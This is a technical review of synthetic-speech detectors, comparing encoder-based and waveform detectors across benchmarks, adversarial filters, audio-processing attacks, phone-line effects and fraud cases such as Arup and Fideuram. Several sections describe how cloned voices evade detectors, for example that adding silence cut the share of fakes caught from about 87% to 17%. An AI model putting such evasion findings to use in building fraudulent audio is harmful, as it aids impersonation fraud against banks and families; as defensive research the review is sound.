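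The last column needs particular caution because the dataset has altered copies of the fakes only, while the real recordings stayed clean. A detector could therefore separate the two groups partly by recognising noise. Noise appears to make fakes easier to detect for half of the detectors, which Sharma and Wang suggest is because it affects real and synthetic speech differently. The overall EERs in the paper, such as 28.98% for the best detector, include these altered copies, so the results on unaltered fakes are more informative.

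Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, examined Qwen3-TTS more closely, which can clone a voice from either a reference recording with its transcript or a vector that describes the speaker. They cloned voices from four kinds of real speech and ran AASIST as released, with its original threshold. Each figure is the share of 100 recordings that AASIST flagged as fake.

| Source of the voices | Real recordings | Qwen3-TTS, recording and transcript | Qwen3-TTS, speaker vector | XTTS-v2 |
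|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 19% | 39% | 6% | 86% |
| Meetings | 17% | 13% | 1% | 89% |
| Acted emotional dialogue | 14% | 10% | 8% | 91% |
| Air-traffic-control radio | 99% | 92% | 87% | 91% |

AASIST flagged the Qwen3-TTS clones more often than real speech in only one of eight comparisons. It caught most clones from XTTS-v2, an older system, but on radio speech it flagged almost everything, including real recordings. A test containing only fakes would make AASIST look excellent on radio speech, because it caught 87% to 92% of the radio clones in the table.

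Baroudi and colleagues conclude that no threshold would help on radio speech. The published rates come from a single threshold, so they do not rule out a better one, although flagging real recordings more often than fakes is a poor sign. In the meeting recordings, three listeners did better than AASIST. Given a real clip and its clone, they mistook the clone for the real one in 27% to 36% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Clones that don't convince people can still evade a detector. The listeners mistook F5-TTS clones for the real clip in only 1% of pairs, but AASIST missed 64% of those clones. King likewise notes that detectors struggle with unseen generators even when those generators produce poor speech.

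The experiment did not include an encoder-based detector. Sharma and Wang tested several on a mixture that includes Qwen3-TTS, but their overall figures do not show the results for that generator separately. It is therefore still unclear whether an encoder helps detect Qwen3-TTS speech.

### Variety in the training data

In *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets*, Yi, Xue and colleagues (2026) changed only the training data of one detector, XLS-R with AASIST. They took 1,000 fake clips from each of 53 generators across four existing collections and added 10,000 real clips from one of those collections, Speechfake-BD. They compared this small mixture with the four full training sets on three test sets that contributed nothing to it, including VoiceWukong, which covers 34 commercial and open-source tools, and FSW, which comes from Chinese social media.

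| Training data | Hours | Generators | In-the-Wild | VoiceWukong | FSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 94 | 53 | 2.1% | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| Speechfake-BD | 859 | 30 | 2.6% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| SpoofCeleb | 1,982 | 10 | 3.6% | 23.6% | 31.9% |
| CD-ADD | 278 | 5 | 9.8% | 25.2% | 29.9% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 604 | 8 | 17.2% | 32.5% | 34.1% |

The mixture had the lowest EER on all three, with about a twentieth as many hours of audio as SpoofCeleb. In a second experiment, Yi and colleagues trained on random fractions of Speechfake-BD and ASVspoof 5 that still included every generator. Performance on other collections was usually best with 10% or 20% of the data and got worse with more, which they attribute to overfitting to the generators in the training set.

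More hours from the same generators therefore did not help. The number of generators does not fully explain the results. CD-ADD has five generators and ASVspoof 5 has eight, yet the detector trained on CD-ADD did better on every test. The mixture also combines fakes that four teams made from different source recordings, so it varies in more than its generators. Müller and colleagues failed to improve RawNet2 when they added 13 generators but no new source of speech, which is consistent with source variety also mattering.

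Li and colleagues trained XLS-R with AASIST on eight collections in turn, and its EER on ML-ITW ranged from 49.4% with ASVspoof 2019 to 27.7% with SpoofCeleb. That 22-point range is more than twice the spread between all the detectors in their main table. SpoofCeleb has only a third as many generators as the SpeechFake set, which gave 32.9%, so its advantage probably comes from something other than the number of generators, such as its recording conditions. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) attributes poor real-world results mainly to training with raw fakes, whereas victims of fake phone calls hear audio that has passed through a communication channel.

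On found recordings, the training data has mattered more than the choice between a waveform classifier and an encoder. The choice still matters when the data is good. Under Lin and colleagues' shared recipe, AASIST's pooled EER was about ten times that of the best encoder. Repeating Yi and colleagues' experiment with a waveform classifier would show whether varied data helps one type of detector more than the other, but nobody appears to have done this.

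### Shortcuts and how to test for them

A shortcut is a cue that separates real from fake recordings in a dataset but is unrelated to synthesis, such as the longer silences around real speech in ASVspoof. Padding short clips with zeros can create a similar cue if the fakes are shorter than the real clips, because the fakes then contain more added silence. Li and colleagues avoided this by repeating short clips until they were long enough, whereas Pagon and colleagues padded theirs with zeros.

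Trimming the silence and testing again is the simplest check, but it only works for a cue that the experimenter already suspects. In *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection*, Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025) used a more general check, training linear classifiers on the outputs of several encoders, including one with random weights. They used two datasets of manipulated videos, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for audio-only detectors. AV-HuBERT is an encoder pretrained on speech and lip movements, and the first column uses the same architecture with random weights.

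| Training set → test set | AV-HuBERT, random weights | AV-HuBERT, pretrained | XLS-R, two billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb → FakeAVCeleb | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| AV-Deepfake1M → AV-Deepfake1M | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| AV-Deepfake1M → FakeAVCeleb | 97.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| FakeAVCeleb → AV-Deepfake1M | 92.0 | 99.0 | 96.6 |

The random encoder did almost as well as XLS-R, even when the training and test data came from different datasets. Both datasets probably contained the same shortcut, and Boldisor and colleagues point to the leading silence. Success on the second dataset therefore may not show that a detector has learned something general, as researchers usually assume it does. Only the margin over the random encoder is evidence that pretraining helped, and for XLS-R it was at most 4.6 points. Pagon and colleagues report no random-encoder control, so an untrained network might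 also detect some of what their probe detected in MLAAD.

Another test is to train only on real speech, so that the model cannot learn to associate short pauses with the label "fake". Boldisor and colleagues trained a small network to predict each frame's representation from the previous ones, then treated large prediction errors as signs of manipulation. This gave an AUROC of 90.6% on AV-Deepfake1M and 80.5% on FakeAVCeleb with AV-HuBERT's audio representations, but only 56.6% and 59.4% with XLS-R. The low scores do not prove that the XLS-R probe had relied on a shortcut, because predicting real speech is a different task and may miss faults that labelled examples would reveal.

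The most direct check is to find which moments raise a detector's score. AV-Deepfake1M suits this because its videos are mostly real, with short fake segments at known times. Boldisor and colleagues used a classifier that scores each frame before combining the scores, so they could compare the high-scoring frames with the fake segments. The random encoders located the fakes much less accurately than they classified whole videos, as expected of detectors that depend on a shortcut. The pretrained audio encoders also responded to the leading silence, but they located the fake segments well. XLS-R seemed to respond most where real speech changes to fake, a cue that a fully synthetic recording would not contain.

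## Tests against attackers who adapt

Most of the fakes in the previous tests came from people who were not trying to evade a detector. Someone who is trying can alter a recording before using it, and the options depend on how much of the detector that person can reach:

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| None | Sending a fake exactly as the generator made it |
| Ordinary audio processing | Altering the recording without feedback from the detector |
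| The detector's scores | Comparing versions of a recording and keeping one that the detector accepts |
| A copy of the encoder | Optimising a change against the encoder and hoping that it also fools the full detector |
| The whole detector | Optimising a change against the exact system in use |

A change optimised to fool one detector sometimes fools another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker without access to a bank's detector can therefore practise on a public one. Encoder-based detectors may be more exposed to this, because the encoder is often free to download even when the classifier on top is secret.

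### The adversarial filters in ASVspoof 5

Seven of the sixteen attacks in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set pass synthetic speech through an optimised filter. Three use Malafide filters, which are designed to make a detector accept the speech as genuine. Another three use Malacopula filters, which are designed to make a speaker-verification system accept it as the target speaker's voice. The remaining attack uses both.

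The contributors' stand-in detectors did not include a pretrained encoder, so the Malafide filters were probably optimised against detectors without one. The filters therefore test whether an attack made for a different kind of detector also works on an encoder-based contest entry, but not how well a filter made for that entry would work.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of the contest compared fakes with and without the filters, using the contest's detection cost, where lower is better. Among the better half of the closed entries, which had no pretrained encoder, Malafide substantially raised the detection cost on a recent text-to-speech system. Malacopula did less harm, as expected of a filter aimed at speaker verification. The winning closed entry even had a lower detection cost on two of the attacks that use Malacopula than on the unfiltered versions.

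In the open condition, where most entries used a pretrained encoder, detection costs fell substantially for every kind of attack. Filtered fakes remained somewhat harder to detect than ordinary ones, but the gap was much smaller. The hardest attack to detect was an unfiltered one, a pre-trained version of the YourTTS voice cloner, with a cost of 0.33.

Later detectors have nearly solved this test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports that the company's commercial detector catches at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with either filter. But the test's recordings have not changed since 2024, and a real attacker could make a new filter for each new detector.

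Resisting these filters also did not make a detector reliable on other datasets. After the contest, Wang and colleagues tested four of the five best open entries on samples from older collections. The four had EERs of 3.3% to 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 but 16.3% to 26.6% on ASVspoof 2019 LA, whose fakes are older and have no adversarial filter.

### Whether any WavLM layer resists the filters

In the WavLM layer study by Mallat and colleagues, the EER stayed above 20% for all seven filtered attacks at every layer. They conclude that the filters remove detectable artefacts at every depth, exposing a fundamental limit of detecting fakes by their artefacts. If so, choosing a different layer would not help.

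However, those figures fit the best layer's overall EER of 6.07% only if the filtered attacks make up less than about 30% of all fakes. If each of the 16 attacks had the same number of recordings, the seven filtered ones would make up 43.75% of the fakes, and the overall EER would be at least 8.75% even if the classifier caught every unfiltered fake. Three unfiltered attacks also had EERs above 30% in the late layers. Including them raises the minimum for layer 11 to about 14.4%, more than twice the reported figure.

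The evaluation set has 542,086 fakes, an average of about 33,900 per attack. The reported figures can agree only if the ten difficult attacks average at most about 14,300 recordings each and the other six at least 66,500. Wang and colleagues mention no such imbalance in their 2024 description of the database. More likely, the per-attack and overall EERs come from different recordings, or one set of figures contains an error. Counting the labels for each attack would show whether an imbalance could explain the figures.

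Even if the separate EERs are right, the filters may not be responsible for all of them. One attack adds Malacopula to a variant of the ToucanTTS system that already had an EER above 30% in the late layers before filtering. Another adds Malafide to the original ToucanTTS. The evidence that the filter had an effect is better for this attack, because the unfiltered version had an EER near zero from the middle layers onward. But the unfiltered fakes were in the development set and the filtered ones were in the evaluation set, which also contains compressed audio.

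The result also comes from linear classifiers on a frozen encoder. Two teams fine-tuned WavLM Base for the contest and came second and third in the open condition, with overall EERs of 3.41% and 3.42%. If filtered fakes made up 30% to 44% of all fakes, each team's system missed at most 8% to 11% of the filtered ones at its equal-error threshold. Both teams combined several classifiers, so fine-tuning may not fully explain their scores. Still, their low error rates make it unlikely that the filters removed all the evidence WavLM could use.

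### The gap between 0.86% and 11.03%

The frozen XLS-R detector built by Beheshti and colleagues had an EER of 0.86% on the ASVspoof 5 development set and 11.03% on the evaluation set. They attribute the whole gap to adversarial attacks, but the sets differ in more than the filters:

| | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8, none with an adversarial filter | 16, seven with an adversarial filter |
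| Compression | None | 11 codec conditions, plus uncompressed speech |
| Speakers | 785 | 737 others |

Seven of the sixteen evaluation attacks build on a system from the development set, for example by giving it a new vocoder or adding a filter. Others have no exact counterpart in that set, including the pre-trained YourTTS, which was hardest for the open contest entries to detect.

The filters alone could account for the whole gap if the detector missed about 25% of the filtered fakes, assuming equal numbers of recordings per attack and no errors on other fakes. New generators could also account for much of it. Compression seems a weaker explanation for this encoder, because Ali and colleagues found that XLS-R's average error across the codec conditions was close to its error on the full set. In the contest, though, speech that had passed through the neural codec Encodec was the hardest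 to classify.

To separate these causes, Beheshti and colleagues could report the EER on uncompressed evaluation speech with and without the seven filtered attacks. If the EER stayed near 1% without those attacks, their explanation would be right.

### Ordinary audio processing

Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *DeePen*, simulated attackers who know nothing about the detector. They applied 17 common changes, such as compression, background music, noise, echo and changes of pitch or speed, to real and fake recordings from ASVspoof 2019 and MLAAD. They ran six public detectors at their normal thresholds. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy (guessing would score 50%). "Altered" is the mean over all 17 changes.

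| Detector | Type | ASVspoof 2019, unaltered | ASVspoof 2019, altered | MLAAD, unaltered | MLAAD, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R with AASIST | Encoder-based | 99.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 73.6% |
| WhisperDF | Encoder-based | 93.5% | 73.6% | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| RawGAT-ST | Waveform classifier | 99.0% | 78.6% | 90.5% | 70.4% |
| RawNet2 | Waveform classifier | 96.5% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 68.6% |
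| Raw PC-DARTS | Waveform classifier | 96.0% | 80.0% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| LCNN | Spectral features | 92.0% | 74.4% | 49.0% | 48.6% |

The XLS-R detector was the most robust on ASVspoof 2019, about 8 points ahead of the best waveform classifier. On MLAAD, it led RawGAT-ST by only 3 points. WhisperDF also uses a pretrained encoder, but it did worse than all three waveform classifiers on altered ASVspoof recordings. A pretrained encoder therefore does not guarantee robustness, and some of XLS-R's advantage may come from RawBoost augmentation, which distorts the training audio.

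Averages understate the danger because an attacker needs only one change that works. Adding silence reduced the share of MLAAD fakes caught from 87% to 17% for the XLS-R detector, from 86% to 14% for RawGAT-ST, and from 77% to 14% for RawNet2. The likely reason is the silence shortcut in ASVspoof 2019. Using the XLS-R encoder did not prevent the detector from learning this shortcut, which the waveform classifiers also learned.

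Other changes mainly made real speech look fake. When Müller and colleagues altered the speed of ASVspoof recordings, the XLS-R detector still caught 99% of the fakes but recognised only 3% of the real recordings as real. Changing the speed would not help someone disguise a cloned voice, but Müller and colleagues point out that an attacker could use it to flood reviewers with false alarms until they stopped trusting the detector.

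The strength of a change matters as much as its type. Reverberation barely affected the XLS-R detector in DeePen but greatly raised the error rate of the one Dowerah and colleagues tested. Neither DeePen nor ASVspoof 5 includes re-recording, where someone plays a fake through a loudspeaker and records it again. DeePen's echo and reverberation imitate only part of that process. Each DeePen figure comes from at most 200 recordings per class, so a difference of a few points between detectors on a single change could be due to chance.

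The commercial detectors had weaknesses too. Müller and colleagues publish detailed results for three, without naming the vendors. One type of frequency filter reduced the share of MLAAD fakes caught from 94% to 13% for one system, from 100% to 48% for another and from 99% to 81% for the third. The vendors' designs are not public, so these results do not help compare encoders with waveform classifiers.

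A cue that survives processing may still be easy for an attacker to imitate. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained classifiers on hand-designed measurements from ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on the 2021 phone-line recordings. With all 36 measurements, the EER rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. With only four measurements of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, it rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The formant measurements were more stable, but the detector using them was hardly more accurate on the phone-line recordings.

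One voice-conversion system in the training data produced speech with an average first formant of 660 Hz, close to the 666 Hz of real speech, though its designers were presumably not trying to defeat a formant detector. An attacker who knew that a detector relied on this cue would know what to match. Sukhdeve and colleagues therefore present the measurements as a way to explain a verdict and do not recommend them as a detector on their own.

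### Retraining on altered recordings

Training can make detectors more robust to many of these changes. Müller and colleagues trained the combined XLS-R and AASIST detector on ASVspoof 2019 and MLAAD, with and without altered copies of the recordings. The table gives accuracy on ASVspoof 2019, averaged over five training runs.

| Change to the test recordings | Ordinary training | Training with all 17 changes |
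|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Background music | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Echo | 59.9% | 93.6% |
| Change of pitch | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| Change of speed | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| High-pass filter | 50.8% | 85.7% |

Across all conditions, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered recordings. Training on one type of alteration also gave some protection against others. Training on altered speed raised accuracy on recordings with altered pitch by 24 points, slightly more than training on altered pitch did.

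Training on nine of the changes gave nearly the same benefit as training on all 17. Müller and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalises to changes not included in it. However, they chose the nine by looking at results against all 17, so the other eight were not a fully independent test. They also retrained only an encoder-based detector, so it is unclear whether a waveform classifier would benefit as much.

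Adversarial training goes further than this, because the defender optimises attacks against the current detector, trains on them, and repeats the process as the detector changes. DeePen used a fixed list of changes, so its results do not show how well a retrained detector would withstand an attacker who optimised a new change against it. The strong open entries in ASVspoof 5 are indirect evidence that detectors can have some resistance without such training, since the official training set contains no filtered attacks. However, the filters were not made to defeat those entries.

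### Public encoders as a shared target

Many detectors use the same few encoders, which is the argument against relying on them. The five best open entries in ASVspoof 5 all used either wav2vec 2.0 Large or WavLM Base. If a detector is a linear probe on frozen XLS-R, only its 1,025 trained parameters can be secret. An attacker who altered a fake so that a shared encoder represented it more like real speech might fool several companies' products at once.

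Fine-tuning gives each company a different copy of the encoder, so an attack built against one copy should transfer less reliably to another. This may be a security benefit that ordinary accuracy tests do not measure. All the copies start from the same weights, however, so the size of the benefit has to be tested.

Waveform classifiers can be public too, as AASIST and RawNet2 are. A company could train its own AASIST on private recordings and keep the weights secret, but an attacker could still practise on the public version. The shared-target argument is therefore strongest against an unmodified public encoder with a small classifier, and weaker as a general argument for waveform classifiers.

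Combining several detectors should make an attack harder, because one recording has to fool all or most of them. But many ensembles are less varied than they seem. The winning open entry in ASVspoof 5 combined six systems that all used wav2vec 2.0 Large, and the runner-up averaged five that all used WavLM Base. A change that disrupted the shared encoder could affect every member. The fourth-placed entry also used hand-designed spectral features, which gave it a source of evidence outside the encoder.

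DeePen's results suggest when combining different detectors would help. On ASVspoof 2019, a high-pass filter cut the share of fakes that RawNet2 caught from 93% to 18%, while the XLS-R detector still caught 97%. Using both could have caught most of the fakes that RawNet2 missed. But adding silence defeated both on MLAAD, so different architectures are not enough if the detectors learned the same shortcut from the same data. An ensemble also needs more computing power, and if it raises an alarm whenever any member does, it will flag more real speech.

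Varied encoders and training data therefore seem a better defence than secrecy alone, though it is uncertain how much they help. ASVspoof 5 used filters that its contributors had prepared in advance, and DeePen used changes that were not tailored to the detector. A direct comparison would train a waveform classifier and an encoder-based detector on the same recordings, then let attackers optimise against each with the same access, computing budget and limit on audible distortion. It would also need to test each attack on the other detector, because an attack that transfers is a greater threat than one that works only on the system it was built for.

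## Use against voice fraud

A detector can stop a fraud only if it is running on the fraudulent call and someone acts on its alarm. Nearly all the other calls it processes will be genuine. Benchmark error rates don't reflect these conditions, which can matter more to a bank than the choice between a waveform classifier and an encoder.

### Where a detector can act

A detector could run in four places, which differ in the audio and the time they allow.

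| Place | Audio | Time for a verdict | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice login at a bank | A few seconds, usually over a phone line | A second or two | The customer has to log in another way |
| Call-centre screening | Minutes of speech, usually over a phone line | Until the agent carries out the request | Extra questions, or a delayed payment |
| The victim's phone | The call as received, including internet calls | Until the victim acts | A needless warning about a relative or colleague |
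| Later investigation | Whatever someone recorded | Days or weeks | Investigators may dismiss a genuine recording |

Voice login gives the detector the least speech, but the bank can compare it with older recordings of the real customer. In a call centre, the detector can keep updating its score while the agent talks to the caller, although more clips from one call add less evidence than independent recordings would. Both uses protect a bank from someone posing as its customer, but they don't protect an executive who gets a call from someone posing as a colleague, because that call never reaches the bank's screening system.

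If that call is an encrypted internet call, only software on the recipient's device can screen it, so a waveform classifier's small size is an advantage. At two bytes per parameter, AASIST takes up about 0.6 megabytes, while an encoder the size of XLS-R takes up about 630 megabytes. The four-layer version of w2v-BERT that did well in Lin and colleagues' tests would need about 210 megabytes. A phone could send the audio to a server instead, but this adds delay and gives another company access to private conversations.

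Investigators have time to run several detectors and ask a voice-cloning company for its records, but the money has usually been transferred by then. They may also have to justify their conclusion in court. Sukhdeve and colleagues argue that a measurement such as a formant frequency can explain why a recording is fake, but a neural network's internal representation cannot.

### Three frauds and the route of each call

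In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (25 million US dollars) to fraudsters. Hong Kong police said that the employee doubted the first message, which asked for a secret transaction, but then joined a video meeting with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. A detector could have helped only if it ran in the meeting software or on the employee's computer, and neither the police nor Arup reported that one was running.

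In 2025, fraudsters cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes the case without naming the minister and says the money was later recovered. The fraudsters called Moratti directly, so a detector at his bank would have had no cloned voice to analyse.

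The same article describes a much larger loss at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. It cites two people familiar with the matter, and both banks declined to comment. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. He then received a phone call in the cloned voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm, who confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to make a series of transfers totaling €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

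Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which helped it recover about €53 million. The sources put the missing sum at about €36 million, but the two figures add up to some €6 million less than the €95 million taken. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the loss as €39.5 million and reports that the fraud also hit Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026) reports that Fideuram's accounts for the first half of 2026 include a €38 million provision for charges outside ordinary operations, compared with none a year earlier. The provision is close in size to the reported losses, which suggests that it covers the fraud.

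Reuters mentions no voice detector in either Italian case. At Fideuram, one could have helped only during the call in the lawyer's voice. The opening message was text. The order to the finance department came from the real chairman, so a detector on the bank's internal lines would have correctly labelled his voice as real. The bank noticed the fraud through the transfers.

### What the official totals count

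The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of 20.9 billion dollars, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of 893 million dollars. The table shows the types of fraud that seem most likely to involve a cloned voice. In "business email compromise", criminals pose as an executive or supplier, sometimes by phone, to get a company to send money.

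| Type of fraud | All losses (million US dollars) | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 8,649 | 632 | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 135 |
| Tech and customer support | 2,135 | 19 | 574 |
| Confidence and romance | 929 | 19 | 626 |
| Government impersonation | 798 | 7 | 260 |
| Employment | 363 | 13 | 691 |

None of these figures is a total for voice cloning. The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to AI, which could mean a chatbot, a fake photograph or a celebrity video. The closest figure is the loss of just over 5 million dollars to "distress" calls, in which criminals may imitate a relative in trouble. The employment figure includes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, but they usually want access to a company's network, and money lost does not measure most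 of that harm.

The label also depends on what victims noticed. Someone who believed a cloned voice may never learn it was synthetic. The FBI takes the gap between total investment losses and those linked to AI as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the same gap would appear if most of these frauds used no AI.

A few large cases can also dominate such totals. The theft of about $108 million from Fideuram was more than three times the year's reported losses in all business email complaints that mentioned AI. If one company doesn't report a loss that large, the total could be much too low.

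Many victims of ordinary fraud don't report it either. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true US cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at 148.2 billion dollars, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud is 6.3 billion. Both estimates are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so the federation appears to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a single factor. Doing so could correct for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

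The totals suggest a limit on what voice detection can achieve. Tech-support and government-impersonation scams, many of them run from call centres, produced more than 80,000 complaints and $2.9 billion in losses. About 1% of those complaints mentioned AI. Even if the true share involving AI is several times higher, many of the callers were probably people speaking in their own voices, whom even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not flag.

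### False alarms in a million calls

Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 100 use a synthetic voice. A detector that misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of real callers catches 95 of the fakes and flags 49,995 of the 999,900 real callers, so about one alarm in 527 is correct. With a stricter threshold, a detector might catch 70% of fakes and flag 0.1% of real callers. That is 70 fakes and about 1,000 real callers, so about one alarm in 15 is correct. If an agent needs three minutes to resolve each alarm, the stricter threshold cuts the work from about 2,500 hours to 53 but misses 25 more fakes.

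In general, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are fake, $d$ the share of fakes caught and $f$ the share of real callers flagged, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When fakes are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false alarm rate, $f$. In this example, with 70% of fakes caught, $f$ would have to be 0.007% for half the alarms to be correct.

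A buyer can't tell from an EER how a detector performs at such low rates. Suppose a detector's scores for real callers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for fakes follow another bell curve, centred higher. The three detectors below differ in how widely the fakes' scores spread, and the centre of the fakes' curve is set so that each detector has an EER of exactly 5%.

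| Standard deviation of the fakes' scores | EER | Fakes caught when flagging 0.1% of real callers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 11% |
| 1 | 5% | 58% |
| 2 | 5% | 82% |

A leaderboard based on EER would rank these detectors as equal, but at the strict threshold one catches seven times as many fakes as another. A buyer should ask for the share of fakes caught at a fixed, low false alarm rate, such as 0.1%, rather than the EER. The threshold should be chosen before the test. The real speech should come from the buyer's own phone lines, and the fakes should include some from generators absent from the training data.

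A small trial can't establish that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Even if the detector flags none of 1,000 real calls, its true rate could easily be higher than that. It takes about 3,000 real calls without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Müller and colleagues' DeePen tests used at most 200 real recordings per condition, so one false alarm amounts to a rate of at least 0.5%.

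If the bank screens only risky calls, a larger share of alarms will be correct because fakes are more common among those calls. Suppose all 100 fakes are among 10,000 calls that ask for a large payment to a new account. The same strict detector still catches 70 of them but flags only about 10 real callers, so seven in eight alarms are correct.

In these examples, false alarms fall on callers at random. In practice, a customer with a poor line or an unusual voice may trigger one on every call. Baroudi and colleagues found an extreme case, in which the detector AASIST flagged nearly all real air-traffic radio as synthetic. An average false-alarm rate can hide a group of customers whom the bank repeatedly treats as suspects.

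A detector will also correctly flag synthetic speech from some callers who are not committing fraud. King describes companies that clone the voices of people who are about to lose their own through illness, and others that change the accents of call-centre workers as they speak. The bank needs another way to verify such callers.

### What a phone line removes

A traditional phone call carries 8,000 samples per second, half the rate that AASIST and XLS-R take as input. A signal at that rate cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz, and phone networks usually pass only the range from about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Much of the energy in sounds such as "s" and "f" and some of the traces that vocoders leave lie above that range. Software can convert the call to 16,000 samples per second, but it can't restore the missing frequencies.

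Compression alters the remaining signal. G.711, the standard landline codec, stores each sample in 8 bits, with finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones. GSM, an early mobile codec, sends the settings of a filter that imitates the vocal tract, along with a simplified version of the rest of the signal. The receiving phone rebuilds the speech from these, so a real caller's voice sent over GSM goes through something close to a vocoder before it reaches the detector.

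Sukhdeve and colleagues tested their hand-designed measurements on the seven line conditions of ASVspoof 2021 LA. Three conditions keep the wider frequency range (uncompressed audio and the codecs G.722 and Opus). The other four are narrowband (two versions of G.711, GSM and a full path through the telephone network). The sharp rise in EER they found with all 36 measurements is only partly an effect of the phone line, because the 2021 recordings also come from generators that were absent from the training data.

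Comparing the seven conditions largely avoids this problem. The EER of the classifier with 36 measurements varied by 13.1 percentage points between the best and worst conditions, and the classifier was unstable on narrowband lines. The EER of the version with only four first-formant measurements varied by 3.4 points. The first formant usually lies well inside the range that a phone line transmits, but the stability may reflect how the formant-tracking software behaves on degraded sound rather than how well the formant itself survives.

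Neural detectors benefit greatly from training on simulated phone audio. On this test set, it cut the error rate of Tak and colleagues' fine-tuned XLS-R detector by about five-sixths, but cut the error rate of the version with AASIST's own filters by only a third. Frozen XLS-R, without such training, did slightly worse than AASIST. An encoder's representations alone are therefore not robust to phone lines. XLS-R's advantage came with fine-tuning and grew with simulated phone audio.

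Phone lines may also reduce detection performance more with some encoders than with others. In Ge and colleagues' tests with missing frequency bands, the Whisper detector relied most on a band that narrowband calls don't carry, while the XLS-R detector relied most on low frequencies, which those calls mostly preserve. This would favour XLS-R for phone calls, though the experiment included no phone audio.

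ASVspoof 2021 LA is also easier than real phone calls in one respect, because its speech was recorded in a studio, while a bank's customers call from noisy places such as cars, kitchens and busy streets.

### Commercial detectors

Several companies sell voice detectors to banks and phone companies, and some of these detectors score well on public tests. On the Speech DF Arena leaderboard in July 2026, the best commercial detector had a pooled EER of 1.59%. In a million calls containing 100 fakes, it would catch 98 of the fakes at its equal-error threshold and flag about 15,900 real callers, so one alarm in 163 would be correct. The vendor would surely recommend a stricter threshold, but the EER does not measure how many fakes the detector would catch at that threshold.

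Independent tests on less familiar material give less encouraging results. The best commercial detector was 89% accurate on Chandra and colleagues' suspected deepfakes, and in the DeePen tests a single frequency filter made one commercial system miss most fakes. Phone lines also filter frequencies, though not necessarily with the same effect, so buyers should ask for results on audio from phone calls.

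Vendors' own figures are harder to use. A bank can learn little from Neural Defend's near-perfect detection rates on ASVspoof 5 unless it also knows what share of its own customers the detector would wrongly flag at the same threshold.

Before buying a detector, a bank can run a silent trial in which the detector scores its calls for a few weeks without affecting them. Because almost every caller is genuine, the share of calls flagged is a good estimate of the false alarm rate on the bank's own lines. To measure detection, staff could place test calls with cloned voices of volunteers, using several recent generators. The trial would not test the detector against fraudsters who alter the audio to evade it.

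### Call-backs and second approvals

Procedural checks don't depend on the sound of the voice. In a call-back, the person who receives a request ends the call and rings the supposed caller on a number already on file. Neither a better voice generator nor a bad phone line helps a fraudster get past this check. A family can do the same after a distress call by ringing the relative directly.

The person who receives a request has to start the check themselves, on a channel that the fraudster did not supply. At Fideuram, the fraudsters provided the confirmation by phoning in the lawyer's voice, and at Arup they provided it through a video meeting, so both victims seemed to have a second source. A call to the chief executive's usual number would probably have exposed the Fideuram request before any money left.

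Call-backs have weaknesses too. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone, so a call to the number on file reaches the criminal. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. People also skip the check when a request is urgent or confidential, and fraudsters know this. Checking an executive's request feels like an accusation unless the company requires it every time.

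Requiring a second person to approve a payment helps only if that person judges the request independently. If the chairman approves a transfer because of a cloned voice and the finance department approves it because the chairman did, both approvals depend on the same fake call. The second person should go back to the original source of the request, or at least check the receiving account.

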